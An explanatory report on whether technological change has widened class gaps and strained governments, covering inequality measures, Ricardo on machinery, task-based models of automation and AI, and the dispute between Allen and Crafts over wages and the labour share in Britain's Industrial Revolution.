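# Historical evidence on whether technological change widens class gaps and strains governments

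## What would it mean for technology to widen class gaps or strain a government?

New machines change what work people are paid to do and how much the owners of land, buildings and equipment can earn. Economists have argued since the early factory age over who gains. Allen (2021) notes in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* that in the first half of the nineteenth century, Malthus, Ricardo and Marx all expected wages to stay at subsistence however much the economy grew. Instead, wages rose along with output from about 1840 until the 1970s, when average pay in the United States began to lag again. Computers, industrial robots and artificial intelligence (AI) have since kept the debate going. The debate is also political, because people who lose from new technology may riot, vote against their governments, or need help that the state struggles to pay for.

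The claim that technology widens class gaps and strains governments combines three questions: whether inequality rose, whether technology caused the rise, and whether governments weakened or reformed as a result. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the others. In the 1790s, for example, war had put the British government in deep financial trouble at the same time as spinning machines were spreading. The public debt rose from £78 million in 1750 to £391.2 million in 1798. *The Failure of the First Income Tax* (Cousins, 2018) traces this debt to a century of expensive wars, the most expensive of which was the one then under way with revolutionary France. A historian who knew only the dates of the machines and the size of the debt could wrongly conclude that the machines had caused the government's trouble.

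### Measuring the gaps

Class here means how people get their living. The class gap is the difference in income, wealth or power between people who live mainly by work and people who live mainly by property. Gaps among workers, such as between an engineer and a cleaner, are separate, and a technology can widen them without making owners better off. Income is what people receive over a year, and wealth is the houses, land, shares and machines they own at a given moment.

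Economists use several measures to track these gaps. The labour share is the fraction of national income that workers receive; the rest goes to owners of capital and land. The top income share is the fraction that the richest 1% or 10% receive, whether from work or property. The skill premium is the extra pay that more educated or skilled workers receive over less skilled ones. The Gini coefficient summarises inequality across the whole distribution on a scale from 0 (all equal) to 1 (one person has everything). Our World in Data's *Measuring inequality* (2023) explains it as the expected gap between the incomes of two randomly chosen people, divided by twice the average income.

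These numbers need not move together. Suppose an economy has a total income of 100 and ten people, of whom one is an owner, three are skilled workers and six are unskilled workers. It adopts one of two machines. The first lets unskilled workers do most of what the skilled workers did. The second does much of the unskilled work and requires skilled workers to run it. To keep the arithmetic simple, neither machine raises total income.

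| | At the start | Machine replaces craft skill | Machine replaces unskilled work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's income | 28 | 34 | 28 |
| Income of each skilled worker | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| Income of each unskilled worker | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Labour share | 72% | 66% | 72% |
| Top 10% income share | 28% | 34% | 28% |
| Skill premium | 100% | 14% | 300% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.44 |

At the start, incomes differ by an average of 6.4 across the 45 possible pairs of people. Dividing that by twice the average income, which is 20, gives a Gini of 0.32. The machine that replaces craft skill widens the class gap by cutting the labour share, but it lowers the Gini because the unskilled workers nearly catch up with the skilled ones, which outweighs the owner's gain. Whether society has become more equal therefore depends on the measure. The machine that replaces unskilled work doesn't change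 how income is divided between the owner and the workers as a group, but each unskilled worker loses a third of their income. Wealth inequality is at its maximum in all three columns because the owner holds all the property.

Real figures diverge in the same way. The Gini responds more to changes around the middle of the distribution than at the extremes, so a modest rise in it can go with a much larger proportional rise in the income share of the top 1%. Atkinson, Piketty and Saez (2009) show in *Top Incomes in the Long Run of History* that if a very small group at the top receives a share S of all income, and G is the Gini among everyone else, the overall Gini is roughly S + (1 − S)G. The top 1%'s share in the US rose by 14 percentage points between 1976 and 2006. With G at 0.40, that rise adds 8.4 points to the overall Gini. The official US Gini, which comes from a household survey, rose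 by only 7.2 points over those years.

A top income share also doesn't measure the class gap directly. Early in the twentieth century, the top 1% lived overwhelmingly on income from capital in every country for which Atkinson and his co-authors could find a breakdown. In recent decades, much of the growth in top incomes has come from very high salaries, which count as labour income and so can raise the top share without lowering the labour share.

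The labour share also has a simple relation to wages, and it explains a good deal of later confusion:

labour share = real product wage ÷ output per worker

The real product wage is money wages divided by the prices of what the economy produces. If output per worker grows faster than that wage, the labour share falls. Living standards depend instead on the real consumption wage, which is money wages divided by the prices of what workers buy. If bread and rent rise in price while cloth gets cheaper, a weaver's family can grow poorer even though the labour share does not change.

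The earnings of the self-employed are hard to classify because they mix pay for work with a return on tools and premises. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, assumes that the self-employed earn the same per hour as employees. The World Inequality Lab (2025) counts 70% of their income as labour income. The International Labour Organization's *Indicator* (2023) estimates their pay from survey data on workers of similar occupation, education and age. Suppose employees earn 60 out of a national income of 100, and the self-employed earn 20 and work a quarter of all hours. The labour share is then 60% with no adjustment, 74% under the World Inequality Lab's rule and 80% under the OECD's. Without an adjustment, the share would rise whenever a cottage weaver took a factory job at the same income, which is a serious drawback when studying a period in which so many people worked at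 home.

### Strain on government

In this report, strain on government means unrest, such as riots, strikes and machine-breaking; loss of trust or electoral support; or pressure on public budgets. A state has to respond with force, reform or spending. One form of strain can lead to another. Pressure on the budget, for example, led Britain to introduce an income tax in 1799 to help pay for its war with France. The tax was unpopular, and Parliament abolished it in 1816 because the public demanded it, according to UK Parliament's *Income tax*. The government lost that revenue until Parliament restored the tax in 1842.

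Reforms are hard to interpret as evidence of strain on a government. When rulers who have resisted a change for decades grant it within months of a wave of riots, they probably felt threatened. But a successful reform also ends the riots, so a quiet decade may mean that the machines did little harm, or that they did a lot of harm and reform or soldiers dealt with the consequences. Some reforms have little to do with distress, since parties also legislate out of conviction or to outbid their rivals. The order of events and what ministers wrote at the time about their motives help to distinguish these cases. A reform can also relieve one kind of strain while adding to another, as when the British welfare reforms of the early twentieth century required new and controversial taxes.

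### Why causes are hard to separate

The effects of machines are hard to separate from those of other changes happening at the same time. While British industry mechanised, the country also fought long wars, its population grew, and Parliament rewrote laws on trade, labour and poor relief. More people looking for work can hold down wages, and a bad harvest can cut what wages buy, even without new machines. An empire and treaties that kept other countries' tariffs low helped raise Britain's share of world manufacturing from about 2% in 1750 to about 23% around 1880, by Allen's figures. The same difficulty applies to recent history. Allen attributes the collapse of factory employment since the 1960s to robots and computers, but also to consumers' shift towards services and, to a lesser degree, to imports from China and other newly industrial countries.

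Wages can also influence technological change. Allen argues that high British wages came first and made labour-saving machines worth inventing. On his account, the spinning jenny, an early machine for making cotton yarn, was profitable in 1770 only in England because labour elsewhere was too cheap relative to equipment. If he is right, high-wage places are more likely to adopt machines, so comparing pay in mechanised and unmechanised places would not isolate the effect of machines on wages.

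One way out is an instrumental variable: a factor that affects the outcome only through the suspected cause. The best-known example concerns schooling. Among American men born in the 1930s, each extra year of education went with about 7% higher earnings, according to the Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021). But people who stay on at school may be abler or more ambitious, and might have earned more anyway. The economists Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger got round this by looking at birthdays. Most American states had children start school in the calendar year in which they turned six, and typically let them leave on their sixteenth birthday. A boy born in January was therefore older when he started than a boy born in December, and could leave with less schooling behind him. Since birthdays presumably have nothing to do with talent, any difference in earnings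 between the two groups should come from the schooling:

effect of a year of school = difference in earnings ÷ difference in years of schooling

Men born in the first quarter of the year had about a tenth of a year less schooling than men born later in the year, and they earned slightly less. *Instrumental Variables and the Search for Identification* (Angrist and Krueger, 2001) reports that the earnings gap divided by the schooling gap was about 10% per year of school. The Nobel summary puts it at 9%.

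The method is reliable only if the instrument is sound. Angrist and Krueger checked theirs by looking at college graduates, whom the leaving age did not affect, and found no relation between their birthdays and earnings. They also explain why weather in Brazil can fail as an instrument for studying coffee prices. It changes the size of the harvest, but traders in New York follow the weather too and may change how much they buy. The estimate also covers only the people whose behaviour the instrument changed. The birthday study is about boys who wanted to leave school early, so its results may not apply to future doctors.

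The equivalent for machines would be something that gave one district more of them than another but had no separate connection to wages or unrest. Such reasons are rare, and even a good one shows only how districts differ, not how machines affect a whole country. Displaced workers move, and they can pull down pay in places and trades that have no new machines. Allen describes British handloom weavers doing this when they crowded into the remaining hand trades.

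### The episodes and the surviving records

The rough chronology in Allen's history covers Britain up to 1867 and mainly the United States afterwards, and he calls all its dates approximate. The version below adds some political landmarks and extends it to the present.

- 1770–1867: factory spinning, power looms, steam and railways. Output per worker grew while the average British real wage stayed flat until about 1840, a stretch that Allen has named Engels' pause. Textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811–16, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing riots of 1830, Parliament widened the vote in 1832, and revolutions spread across Europe in 1848.
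- 1867–1973: electricity, chemicals, cars and the assembly line. Wages and output per worker rose together. Germany began compulsory sickness insurance in 1883, and other states built welfare systems of their own, with two world wars in between.
- 1973–2020: computers and industrial robots. Manufacturing jobs gave way to services, some very well paid and many badly paid. Average pay barely rose in the US, and in Britain its growth petered out after the 1980s.
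- 2020–2026: generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code on request and reached a mass public with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

Allen sees a pattern in which pay kept up with output while an established system was expanding, but fell behind when a new system was displacing it, first when factories replaced cottage industry and later when services replaced factories. Inequality began rising again after 1973, which is a problem for the Kuznets curve, the older hypothesis that inequality rises and then falls as a country industrialises. But Allen's pattern rests on only two periods of disruption, and the wage figures for the earlier one are disputed.

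The dispute is partly about wage records. Most early records give pay by the day, and nobody knows how many days people worked. At a shilling a day, a labourer who works 300 days a year earns a fifth more than one who works 250, but the records show the same wage for both. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal wages?*, avoided this problem by collecting the pay of English workers hired by the year. They concluded that estimates based on day wages had set incomes too low for the Industrial Revolution and too high for the Middle Ages. The day rates may also be wrong. Stephenson (2018), in *‘Real’ wages?*, re-examined the London building sites behind the standard series for 1650–1800, where large contractors had come to run much of the work, and found that the men received substantially less than historians had thought. This matters for Allen's argument, which depends on English labour having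 been expensive before mechanisation.

Tax records are the main source on the rich, but for most countries they start late. The modern income tax dates from 1913 in the US and 1914 in France. These records don't show how the poor fared, and they miss income that taxpayers hid. Britain's records start earlier but have a long gap. Atkinson and his colleagues found a published distribution of incomes for 1801 but no figures on total income for the rest of the nineteenth century, because the government had switched to taxing each kind of income separately. The 1801 figures also have problems. Historians believed that Parliament had destroyed the records of that first tax until Arthur Hope-Jones found duplicates and published a study of them in 1939. From the surviving accounts, Cousins calculates that the government collected only 27% of what it expected from commerce, compared with 81% from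 other kinds of income. Part of that shortfall could reflect an over-optimistic forecast, but Cousins attributes most of it to evasion by merchants and traders, who were among those whose fortunes were growing with the new industries.

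## How can a machine raise output and still lower wages?

An employer gains nothing by paying a worker more than that worker adds to the business. A machine can raise total output while reducing what each worker adds, so wages can fall even as the country grows richer. Economists were slow to accept this. David Ricardo, the most influential economist of his day, told fellow members of Parliament in 1819 that machines did not reduce employers' need for workers, but in 1821 he published a chapter arguing that they could.

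### Ricardo's reversal

Ricardo at first argued that machinery benefits workers along with everyone else. In his example, a new machine lets the same number of workers make four times as many stockings, but customers want only twice as many. Some stocking-makers lose their jobs, but the capital that used to pay them still exists, and its owner will want to use it to make something else. People's wants for clothes and furniture have no obvious limit, so people will buy the new product. Workers gain because wages hold up while stockings get cheaper.

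In 1821 David Ricardo added a chapter called "On Machinery" to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He still thought landlords and capitalists gained from machines, but he no longer thought workers always did. He wrote that he had wrongly assumed that whenever owners' income rises, the total output that supports workers must rise too.

He made the point with an imaginary capitalist who farms and manufactures necessities. Of the man's £20,000 of capital, £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 is in food and other necessities, which he pays to his workers as wages. In a year they produce goods worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000 that he spends on himself. One year he sets half the workers to building a machine.

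| | Before | While half the workers build the machine | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Left to pay next year's wages | £13,000 | £5,500 | £5,500 |

When the machine is finished, the capitalist is as rich as before, but £7,500 of his wealth is now tied up in it and can't be paid out as wages. More than half the jobs disappear. His profit is unchanged, so he has no reason to object. Output per pound of wages rises from £1.15 to £1.36, while the labour share falls from 87% to 73%.

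Total output halves in this example, so the machine harms workers without making the country richer. Ricardo also gave a case in which output can grow. A farmer who employs a hundred men finds that he could produce more by replacing fifty of them with horses and feeding the horses the food those men received. The farm then yields more, but the fifty men are out of work unless the extra income is large enough to employ them as well.

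In the machine example, the capitalist earns £2,000 either way and so has no motive to build the machine. Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, supply a motive by assuming that the machine suits only some land, and not the worst land in use. The farmer expects an extra profit, but once the machine is in use, landlords take the gain as higher rent. The effect on employment then depends on how landlords spend that rent. If they buy luxuries that workers make by hand, an extra £8,250 of rent would restore all the lost jobs.

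Ricardo added so many qualifications that readers have disagreed ever since about what he meant. He explained that he had imagined a sudden invention, whereas real ones arrive gradually and are mostly funded by new savings rather than by money already set aside for wages. Cheaper goods would also let owners save more and eventually hire more workers. A country that discouraged machines would drive its capital abroad, where it would employ none of that country's workers. Hollander (2019), in *Retrospectives*, reports that Malthus and the economist J. R. McCulloch took the chapter as support for workers who opposed machinery, while John Stuart Mill and John Hicks read it as an argument against them.

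The reason Ricardo changed his mind is uncertain. John Barton, a writer on the condition of the labouring classes, had put much the same argument to him in 1817, and Ricardo had rejected it. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, think events persuaded him. As a member of Parliament, he sat on a committee on poor relief from 1819, when the falling pay of handloom weavers was causing loud protests. The timing is consistent with their view, but nobody has found a statement from Ricardo confirming it.

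Malthus blamed low wages on population growth. He argued that when pay rose above subsistence, people married earlier and more of their children survived, until the extra workers pushed pay down again. Marx, writing in the 1860s, blamed labour-saving technology. He thought competition drove capitalists to adopt it, so that machines took a growing share of each new investment and wages a shrinking one. He called the displaced workers an industrial reserve army, and argued that their need for jobs held wages down even if the population barely grew.

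These accounts imply different statistics. If Malthus was right, more people live off the same land, so output per worker falls back along with the wage, and the labour share need not change. If Marx was right, output per worker keeps rising while the wage does not, so the labour share falls. Ricardo ended up closer to Marx on this point. He expected demand for labour to grow as capital grew, but less and less in proportion to it.

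### The task model

Real wages for American men with little education fell over several decades. For much of the late twentieth century, economists modelled new technology as making workers or machines better at everything they did. In such models, technology could favour skilled workers and widen the gap between them and the rest, but it could not cut the real wages of the less skilled. In *A task-based approach to inequality*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024) set out an alternative model in which it can.

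Production can be treated as a list of tasks. Making a smartphone, for example, involves designing it, making the chips and the screen, assembling the parts, keeping the accounts and selling the phone. Employers give each task to the worker or machine that can do it most cheaply. Automation means that a machine becomes able to do a task that people did before.

Automating tasks has two opposing effects on wages. Workers crowd into the remaining tasks, which lowers the demand for each worker (the displacement effect). But production also gets cheaper and the economy grows, which raises the demand for work in the tasks that people still do (the productivity effect). The real product wage is output per worker multiplied by the labour share, so it falls if the labour share shrinks by a larger percentage than output per worker grows.

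Suppose that the labour share equals the fraction of tasks that people do, as it does in the model when each task takes a fixed proportion of total spending. People do 60% of the tasks and output per worker is 100, so the wage is 60. Machines then take over some of the tasks, leaving people with 50%. If output per worker rises by 10%, to 110, the wage still falls to 55. Output per worker has to rise by 20%, to 120, for the wage to stay at 60.

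How much output rises depends on how much cheaper the machine is than the workers it replaces. For a small change:

rise in output = labour share × fraction of workers' tasks automated × cost saving on those tasks

Suppose the labour share is 60% and machines take over 1% of the tasks people do, at 30% less than the cost of the labour, which is Acemoglu and Restrepo's figure for industrial robots. Output then rises by only 0.18%, while the labour share falls by 1%, so the wage drops by about 0.8%. If the machines saved almost nothing, the wage would fall by nearly 1%. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that mediocre inventions, which they call "so-so" technologies, harm workers most, because brilliant ones also generate a lot of new demand.

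That calculation holds the amount of capital fixed. Firms that can use machines in more tasks will want more machines, and if savers or foreign lenders provide the money at an unchanged cost, the wage rises instead of falling. Owners of capital then earn only their usual return, so competition passes the whole saving to workers. The saving is worth 0.18% of output, and workers receive 60% of output, so the wage rises by 0.3%. This requires capital per worker to grow by about 2.8%. The labour share still falls, because output per worker rises by 1.3%, which is more than the wage rises.

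The same invention can therefore lower wages while capital is scarce and raise them later. This delay is central to Allen's growth model of industrialising Britain. But the calculation assumes that all workers are alike. When they differ, the average wage can rise even though the people whose tasks the machine took over are worse off.

New tasks are the other offsetting force. In the example where machines cut people's fraction of tasks from 60% to 50%, suppose new kinds of work bring it back to 55%. Output per worker then needs to rise by only about 9% to keep the wage at 60. Acemoglu and Restrepo give engineering design, most back-office work and all programming as examples of tasks that are new since the first half of the twentieth century. They argue that automation alone would have pushed the labour share down continuously, which is not what happened over most of the past 200 years.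 But under the theory, new tasks may still arrive too late, or displaced workers may be unable to do them.

People often say that a technology is safe for workers if it helps them instead of replacing them. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, warn against this way of speaking, because a better tool for an existing task and a new task can have opposite effects on pay. They distinguish four kinds of technology:

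| Technology | Example | Real wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine takes over a task that people did | Welding robot | Can fall for displaced workers | Always falls |
| New task for people | Technical work with computer-aided design | Tend to rise for all groups | Rises |
| Better tool for a task that people already do | Better drill | Small effect; can fall for the workers who use it | Can go either way |
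| Better machine for a task that machines already do | Improved inventory software | Always rise | Small effect either way |

A drill can lower workers' pay even though it doesn't replace them. If each worker can drill twice as many holes but customers want hardly any more, employers need fewer drillers, and wages can fall as a result.

Economists who have adapted this framework to AI reach different conclusions about wages. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI lowers the wage if it is a perfect substitute for labour and raises it if the two complement each other, though the labour share falls even when the wage rises. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), where machines improve as firms collect data, the long-run outcome depends on how easily one task can replace another. If tasks are poor substitutes, the productivity and displacement effects can cancel exactly, so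 that wages stop growing. If tasks can replace one another easily enough, some work stays with people and their wages keep growing. Displacement in such models need not mean unemployment; *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) assumes that everyone has a job throughout and uses the word only for tasks that move from people to machines.

### Gaps among workers

Technology can also change how workers share the labour income among themselves. If machines take over tasks that unskilled workers did, those workers compete for fewer tasks, and their pay falls relative to that of skilled workers. The size of the change is simple to state:

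rise in skilled pay relative to unskilled pay = fraction of unskilled tasks automated ÷ elasticity of substitution between the two groups

If machines take over a tenth of unskilled tasks and the elasticity is 2, relative pay shifts by about 5%. The cost saving does not appear in the formula, so a machine that barely improves productivity can still widen the gap. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that in the older models, a 1% rise in the demand for skill required productivity to rise by 0.83%. They regard this as a serious fault, because US inequality grew a great deal while productivity grew slowly.

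The effect reverses when machines replace skilled work. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that many famous inventions of the Industrial Revolution automated spinning, weaving and knitting that skilled artisans had done, and that AI may also replace skilled work. A technology can also lower the skill premium without fully automating a difficult job, by making it simple enough for less skilled people to do. New tasks can raise or lower the premium, depending on who does them.

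When displaced workers push down pay in the jobs they move into, some of the people already there move to other jobs. Acemoglu and colleagues call these moves ripple effects. The moves make the displaced workers' losses smaller and other groups' losses larger.

### Does it take bargaining power?

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that wages follow productivity only when two conditions hold. The first is that technology raises the marginal product of labour, meaning the value of what one more worker adds, which can differ greatly from average output per worker. Suppose a hundred handloom weavers make 1,000 pieces of cloth a week. The owner installs power looms, and 20 people now make 1,200. Average output per worker has risen from 10 pieces to 60, but a twenty-first worker with no loom to tend would add almost nothing, so the owner has no reason to hire that person or raise wages to attract anyone.

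The second condition is that workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains. In early industrial Britain, fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and the law prevented workers from bargaining collectively. When workers can't easily find another job, employers can keep most of the gains from a new machine even if it makes each worker more valuable. Some technologies also weaken workers directly by letting employers watch them closely, so that employers have less need to pay them well to make them work hard.

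This second condition draws on the historian E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), which covers much more than pay. Handloom weavers had largely chosen when and how hard to work. The whole family worked at home, with children winding bobbins and checking the cloth, and they could talk, sing and eat when they liked. Many weavers sold their cloth instead of their labour, so they were closer to small businesspeople than to employees. In a factory the owner set the hours and supervised the work, and Thompson wrote that to enter one was to become "a servant or a 'hand'".

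Acemoglu and Johnson connect this loss of independence to wages. A weaver who owned a loom and could sell to several merchants could leave one for another. Sources from the period say that factory owners in the same district agreed not to hire workers who had quit one another's mills. Thompson's point also limits what wage series can measure. If people disliked factory discipline as much as he thought, part of a higher factory wage only compensated for the conditions, and a family could earn more without feeling better off.

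Economists with more faith in markets reply that organised power isn't necessary. If workers add more than they cost, rival employers will bid for them until wages catch up. Rival producers will also cut prices, so everyone who buys the product gains. On this view, automation in one industry makes consumers and firms richer, and their spending creates jobs in other industries.

Cotton spinning offers good evidence that workers don't always need bargaining power to gain from new machines. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early eighteenth century and about 300 by around 1795. The machines displaced many home spinners, but cheap yarn created so much demand for weaving that handloom weavers prospered until about 1800. The weavers had neither the vote nor the right to bargain collectively, but their marginal product was rising and many merchants needed cloth.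 The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, thought the weavers' prosperity was why workers stopped attacking spinning machinery after the riots of 1779.

More recent evidence also counts against bargaining power as the main explanation for wage gaps among workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, found that the decline of trade unions did not appear to play a major part in the growth of American wage inequality. But unions could still affect how income is divided between workers and owners.

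Cheaper goods do raise what wages can buy, but often only slightly, because the gain depends on what workers buy. If cloth takes a tenth of a family's budget and its price halves, the family's wages buy about 5% more, which can't make up for a large pay cut. Competition also takes time to work. When power looms replaced handloom weavers, spinning was already mechanised and no other industry nearby was growing fast enough to employ them.

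Both sides accept Acemoglu and Johnson's first condition, since bidding between employers can raise wages only if an extra worker is worth more to them. They disagree about how often employers compete hard enough to make the second condition unnecessary. British history after 1850 does little to settle this, because the technological and political conditions improved together. Railways and heavy industry created new kinds of work in the same decades that more men gained the vote and trade unions gained the power to negotiate.

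## Did workers fall behind owners in Britain's Industrial Revolution?

In 1845 Friedrich Engels, who would soon write the *Communist Manifesto* with Marx, accused England's industrialists of growing "rich on the misery of the mass of wage earners". Economic historians still disagree about whether he was right. Most accept that output per worker rose faster than workers' living standards in the early decades of industrialisation, but they dispute how large the gap was and whether the difference went to owners.

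Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, concluded that Engels had been largely correct about his own time. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and the average real wage by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, wages grew faster than output, with the real wage up 123% and output per worker up 90%. By Allen's estimates, the labour share fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about half in the mid-nineteenth, while the profit share rose from about 20% to over 40%. The profit rate (annual profits as a percentage of capital invested) rose from about 10% to over 20%. The labour share returned to its earlier level by about 1900, then fell again somewhat in the decade before the First World War.

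The profit figures are less reliable than the wage figures. Allen calculated profits by subtracting wages and rents from gross domestic product (GDP), so any error in those numbers also affects his profit figures. Owners also ran most businesses, and although Allen deducted a salary for their work, the remainder still included a reward for business skill. As a partial check, surviving accounts show that cotton firms earned 9–13% a year around 1800 and woollen firms earned 12–16% in the 1850s. About half of the woollen firms' capital was credit to customers, which earned less, so Allen estimates that their buildings and machines returned over 20%.

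### Allen's explanation

Allen built a growth model to explain why wages stalled and then recovered. He assumed that only people with property saved, because household budgets from the period indicate that workers on average saved nothing. Investment therefore had to come from profits and rents. Allen estimated that capitalists saved about 20% of their income and landlords about 14%:

investment = 0.196 × profits + 0.138 × rents

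If profits rise from 20% to 40% of national income while rents fall from 20% to 10%, investment grows from 6.7% of national income to 9.2%. A shift of income towards capitalists therefore speeds up the building of factories, houses and railways.

He also concluded that capital and labour were poor substitutes for each other. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other when their relative cost changes, was about 0.2 in 1810. Much of the investment of the time went into housing and other urban infrastructure, which extra labour could not replace. Most industries also had little choice of equipment. In the 1760s, English weavers used much the same looms as Indian weavers, although English wages were far higher.

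New technology in this model lets each worker produce what used to take more than one, which enlarges the "effective" workforce. Capital becomes scarcer relative to that workforce, so its owners can charge more for it. With an elasticity of 0.2, a 1% fall in capital per effective worker raises the return on capital by about 5% relative to the pay of an effective worker, and profits by about 4% relative to wages. If the elasticity were 1, the higher return would exactly offset the scarcity, and the division of income would not change.

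When technical progress sped up after 1800, profits rose and wages stalled. Capitalists invested part of their gains, and investment climbed from about 6% of GDP in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s and 1840s. This investment helped capital grow as fast as the effective workforce by the middle of the century, and wages began to rise with productivity. Allen thinks Marx described the first stage well but was wrong to expect it to continue.

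Allen chose the model's production function to match the division of income in 1770 and 1860, and he set the pace of technical progress so that the model's GDP would equal actual GDP in a handful of benchmark years. The model's fit to those figures is therefore not evidence that it is right. But he used no data on the division of income for the years between 1770 and 1860, or after 1860, and the model still reproduced the timing of the wage stagnation and of the rise in profits. It also followed wages fairly well up to 1913, though with larger errors once Britain had opened up to foreign grain, foreign investment and mass emigration.

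So Allen tested the timing of the fall in the labour share but assumed the fall itself. He calibrated the model to a drop of 10 percentage points between 1770 and 1860, and derived his low elasticity of substitution from the change in shares. If the labour share did not fall, much of the case for the model would be lost.

### Did the labour share fall?

Nicholas Crafts argued in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020) that workers' share of national income had fallen little, if at all. Crafts was one of the two historians whose output estimates Allen had used, and he returned to the question partly because economists had begun citing Engels' pause in discussions of AI. He found that even the older data showed a smaller gap than the well-known comparison of 46% growth in output per worker with 12% growth in real wages. Allen's sources imply that output per worker grew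 by 39% between 1780 and 1840, and his price index implies that real wages grew by 18%. Newer GDP estimates by Stephen Broadberry and colleagues (2015) put the growth in output per worker at 38%.

Crafts's main objection was that Allen had used the wrong kind of real wage. Crafts calculated the labour share from a base year:

labour share = base-year share × growth of real product wage ÷ growth of output per worker

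Each growth term is the later value divided by the base-year value. Crafts began with a labour share of 55.8% in 1800. By 1840 the real product wage had grown to 1.342 times its 1800 level and output per worker to 1.264 times, which gives a labour share of 59.2%. The real consumption wage had grown to only 1.163 times its 1800 level. Using it in place of the product wage would give 51.3%, close to the 49.0% in Allen's data.

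The labour share depends on the product wage, which measures wages against the price of what workers produce, not on what wages could buy. The two diverged because Britain was exporting more and more cotton cloth at falling prices. Between 1801 and 1840, its export prices fell by 44% relative to its import prices. Workers could therefore receive the same share of the value of production as before without being able to buy much more food.

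Allen partly anticipated this point by also calculating the labour share from money values, which requires no price index. He found that it fell from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841, but he used an older estimate of money GDP that the Broadberry figures have since replaced. The new output data matter even more for later years. Between 1800 and 1860, output per worker grew by about 69% on Allen's figures and by 44% on the newer ones. By 1860 this difference explains more of the gap between the two historians than the choice of wage does.

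Allen's later work also agrees better with Crafts than with Allen's own earlier series. In *Class structure and inequality during the industrial revolution* (2019), Allen used social tables, which are estimates made at the time of how many families belonged to each class and how much they earned. He grouped the families into six classes for 1688, 1759, 1798, 1846 and 1867. The economic historian Gregory Clark made a separate estimate by adding up wages, rents and returns on capital. The table below gives the labour share in each set of figures, as Crafts reports them.

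| | About 1770 | About 1800 | About 1840 | About 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen, 2009 | 56.5% | 55.8% | 49.0% | 44.4% |
| Crafts | 61.0% | 55.8% | 59.2% | 60.2% |
| Clark | 58.4% | 57.7% | 64.5% | 65.1% |
| Allen, 2019 (1759, 1798, 1846, 1867) | 59.1% | 56.6% | 56.6% | 55.1% |

The large fall in the labour share after 1800 appears only in Allen's 2009 figures. These estimates are not fully independent, since Crafts took his 1800 starting value from Allen's data. But a separate study of British growth by Matthews, Feinstein and Odling-Smee put the labour share at 57.8% in 1856, far above Allen's original figure. On balance, the evidence is now against a long decline in the labour share in the first half of the nineteenth century.

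Capitalists still did very well. On Crafts's figures, profits rose from 17.2% of national income in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, and the profit rate rose from 9.8% to 16.9%. Most of the gain in share came at the expense of landlords, whose rents fell from 21.8% of national income to 8.5%. In the social tables, capital's share also rose by 7.8 percentage points between 1798 and 1846, while land's fell by the same amount and labour's did not change. The gap between workers and property owners as a whole was therefore about as wide in 1860 as in 1770, though manufacturers and merchants had gained on landowners.

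Crafts finds a temporary fall in workers' share of income, but he dates it earlier than Allen did. The share fell by about 5 percentage points between 1770 and 1800 and had recovered by 1830. He suggests that "Engels' pause" suits the late eighteenth century better than the decades Engels was writing about.

Both historians may also have underestimated the labour share in the mid-nineteenth century. Their wage series follow manual workers. In 2009, Allen added 14% to allow for salaried and self-employed people and kept that mark-up constant throughout. But his social tables show the lower middle class growing from 8.6% of families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846, while manual workers stayed at about 61%. If better-paid work spread that quickly, average earnings probably grew faster than manual wages, although some of the lower middle class lived partly on business profits.

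Inequality can change even when the labour share is steady. Allen calculated Gini coefficients from the same social tables and found that overall inequality in Britain rose and then fell.

The most recent reassessment, Kushnarev's (2026) master's dissertation *Labour market concentration since the British industrial revolution*, also finds no sustained fall in the British labour share. It reports a long-run rise since 1750, with a sharp drop between about 1845 and 1865. The drop coincides with the time when Allen thought workers had begun to catch up, but it may partly result from how the data were assembled, because Kushnarev joined two series and the earlier one ends in 1850.

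### Which wages, and at what prices?

All these labour shares depend on estimates of what people earned. Allen and Crafts both used the money earnings of manual workers that Charles Feinstein, an economic historian, had assembled from many trades. Other historians have reached much more cheerful conclusions about living standards. According to Crafts, their estimates of growth in the real consumption wage between 1780 and 1840 compare as follows:

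| Series | Growth in real consumption wage, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Feinstein's earnings with Allen's prices | 18% |
| *Unreal wages?* | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

Output per worker rose by 38% over the same years. By Clark's figures, workers therefore did better than the economy as a whole, while by Humphries and Weisdorf's figures in *Unreal wages?*, they roughly kept up with it.

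Clark's optimism comes mainly from his price index. Humphries and Weisdorf list Clark's day wages for farm workers alongside Allen's cost for a basket of goods. Measured in those baskets, the wages rose by only 14% between the 1780s and the 1840s, close to Feinstein's result. Allen accepts that some of Clark's prices improve on Feinstein's but thinks others are worse. He combined what he considered the best of both and got an index much nearer to Feinstein's. He also found that wages stopped rising for a time even on Clark's index, though less income shifted away from labour.

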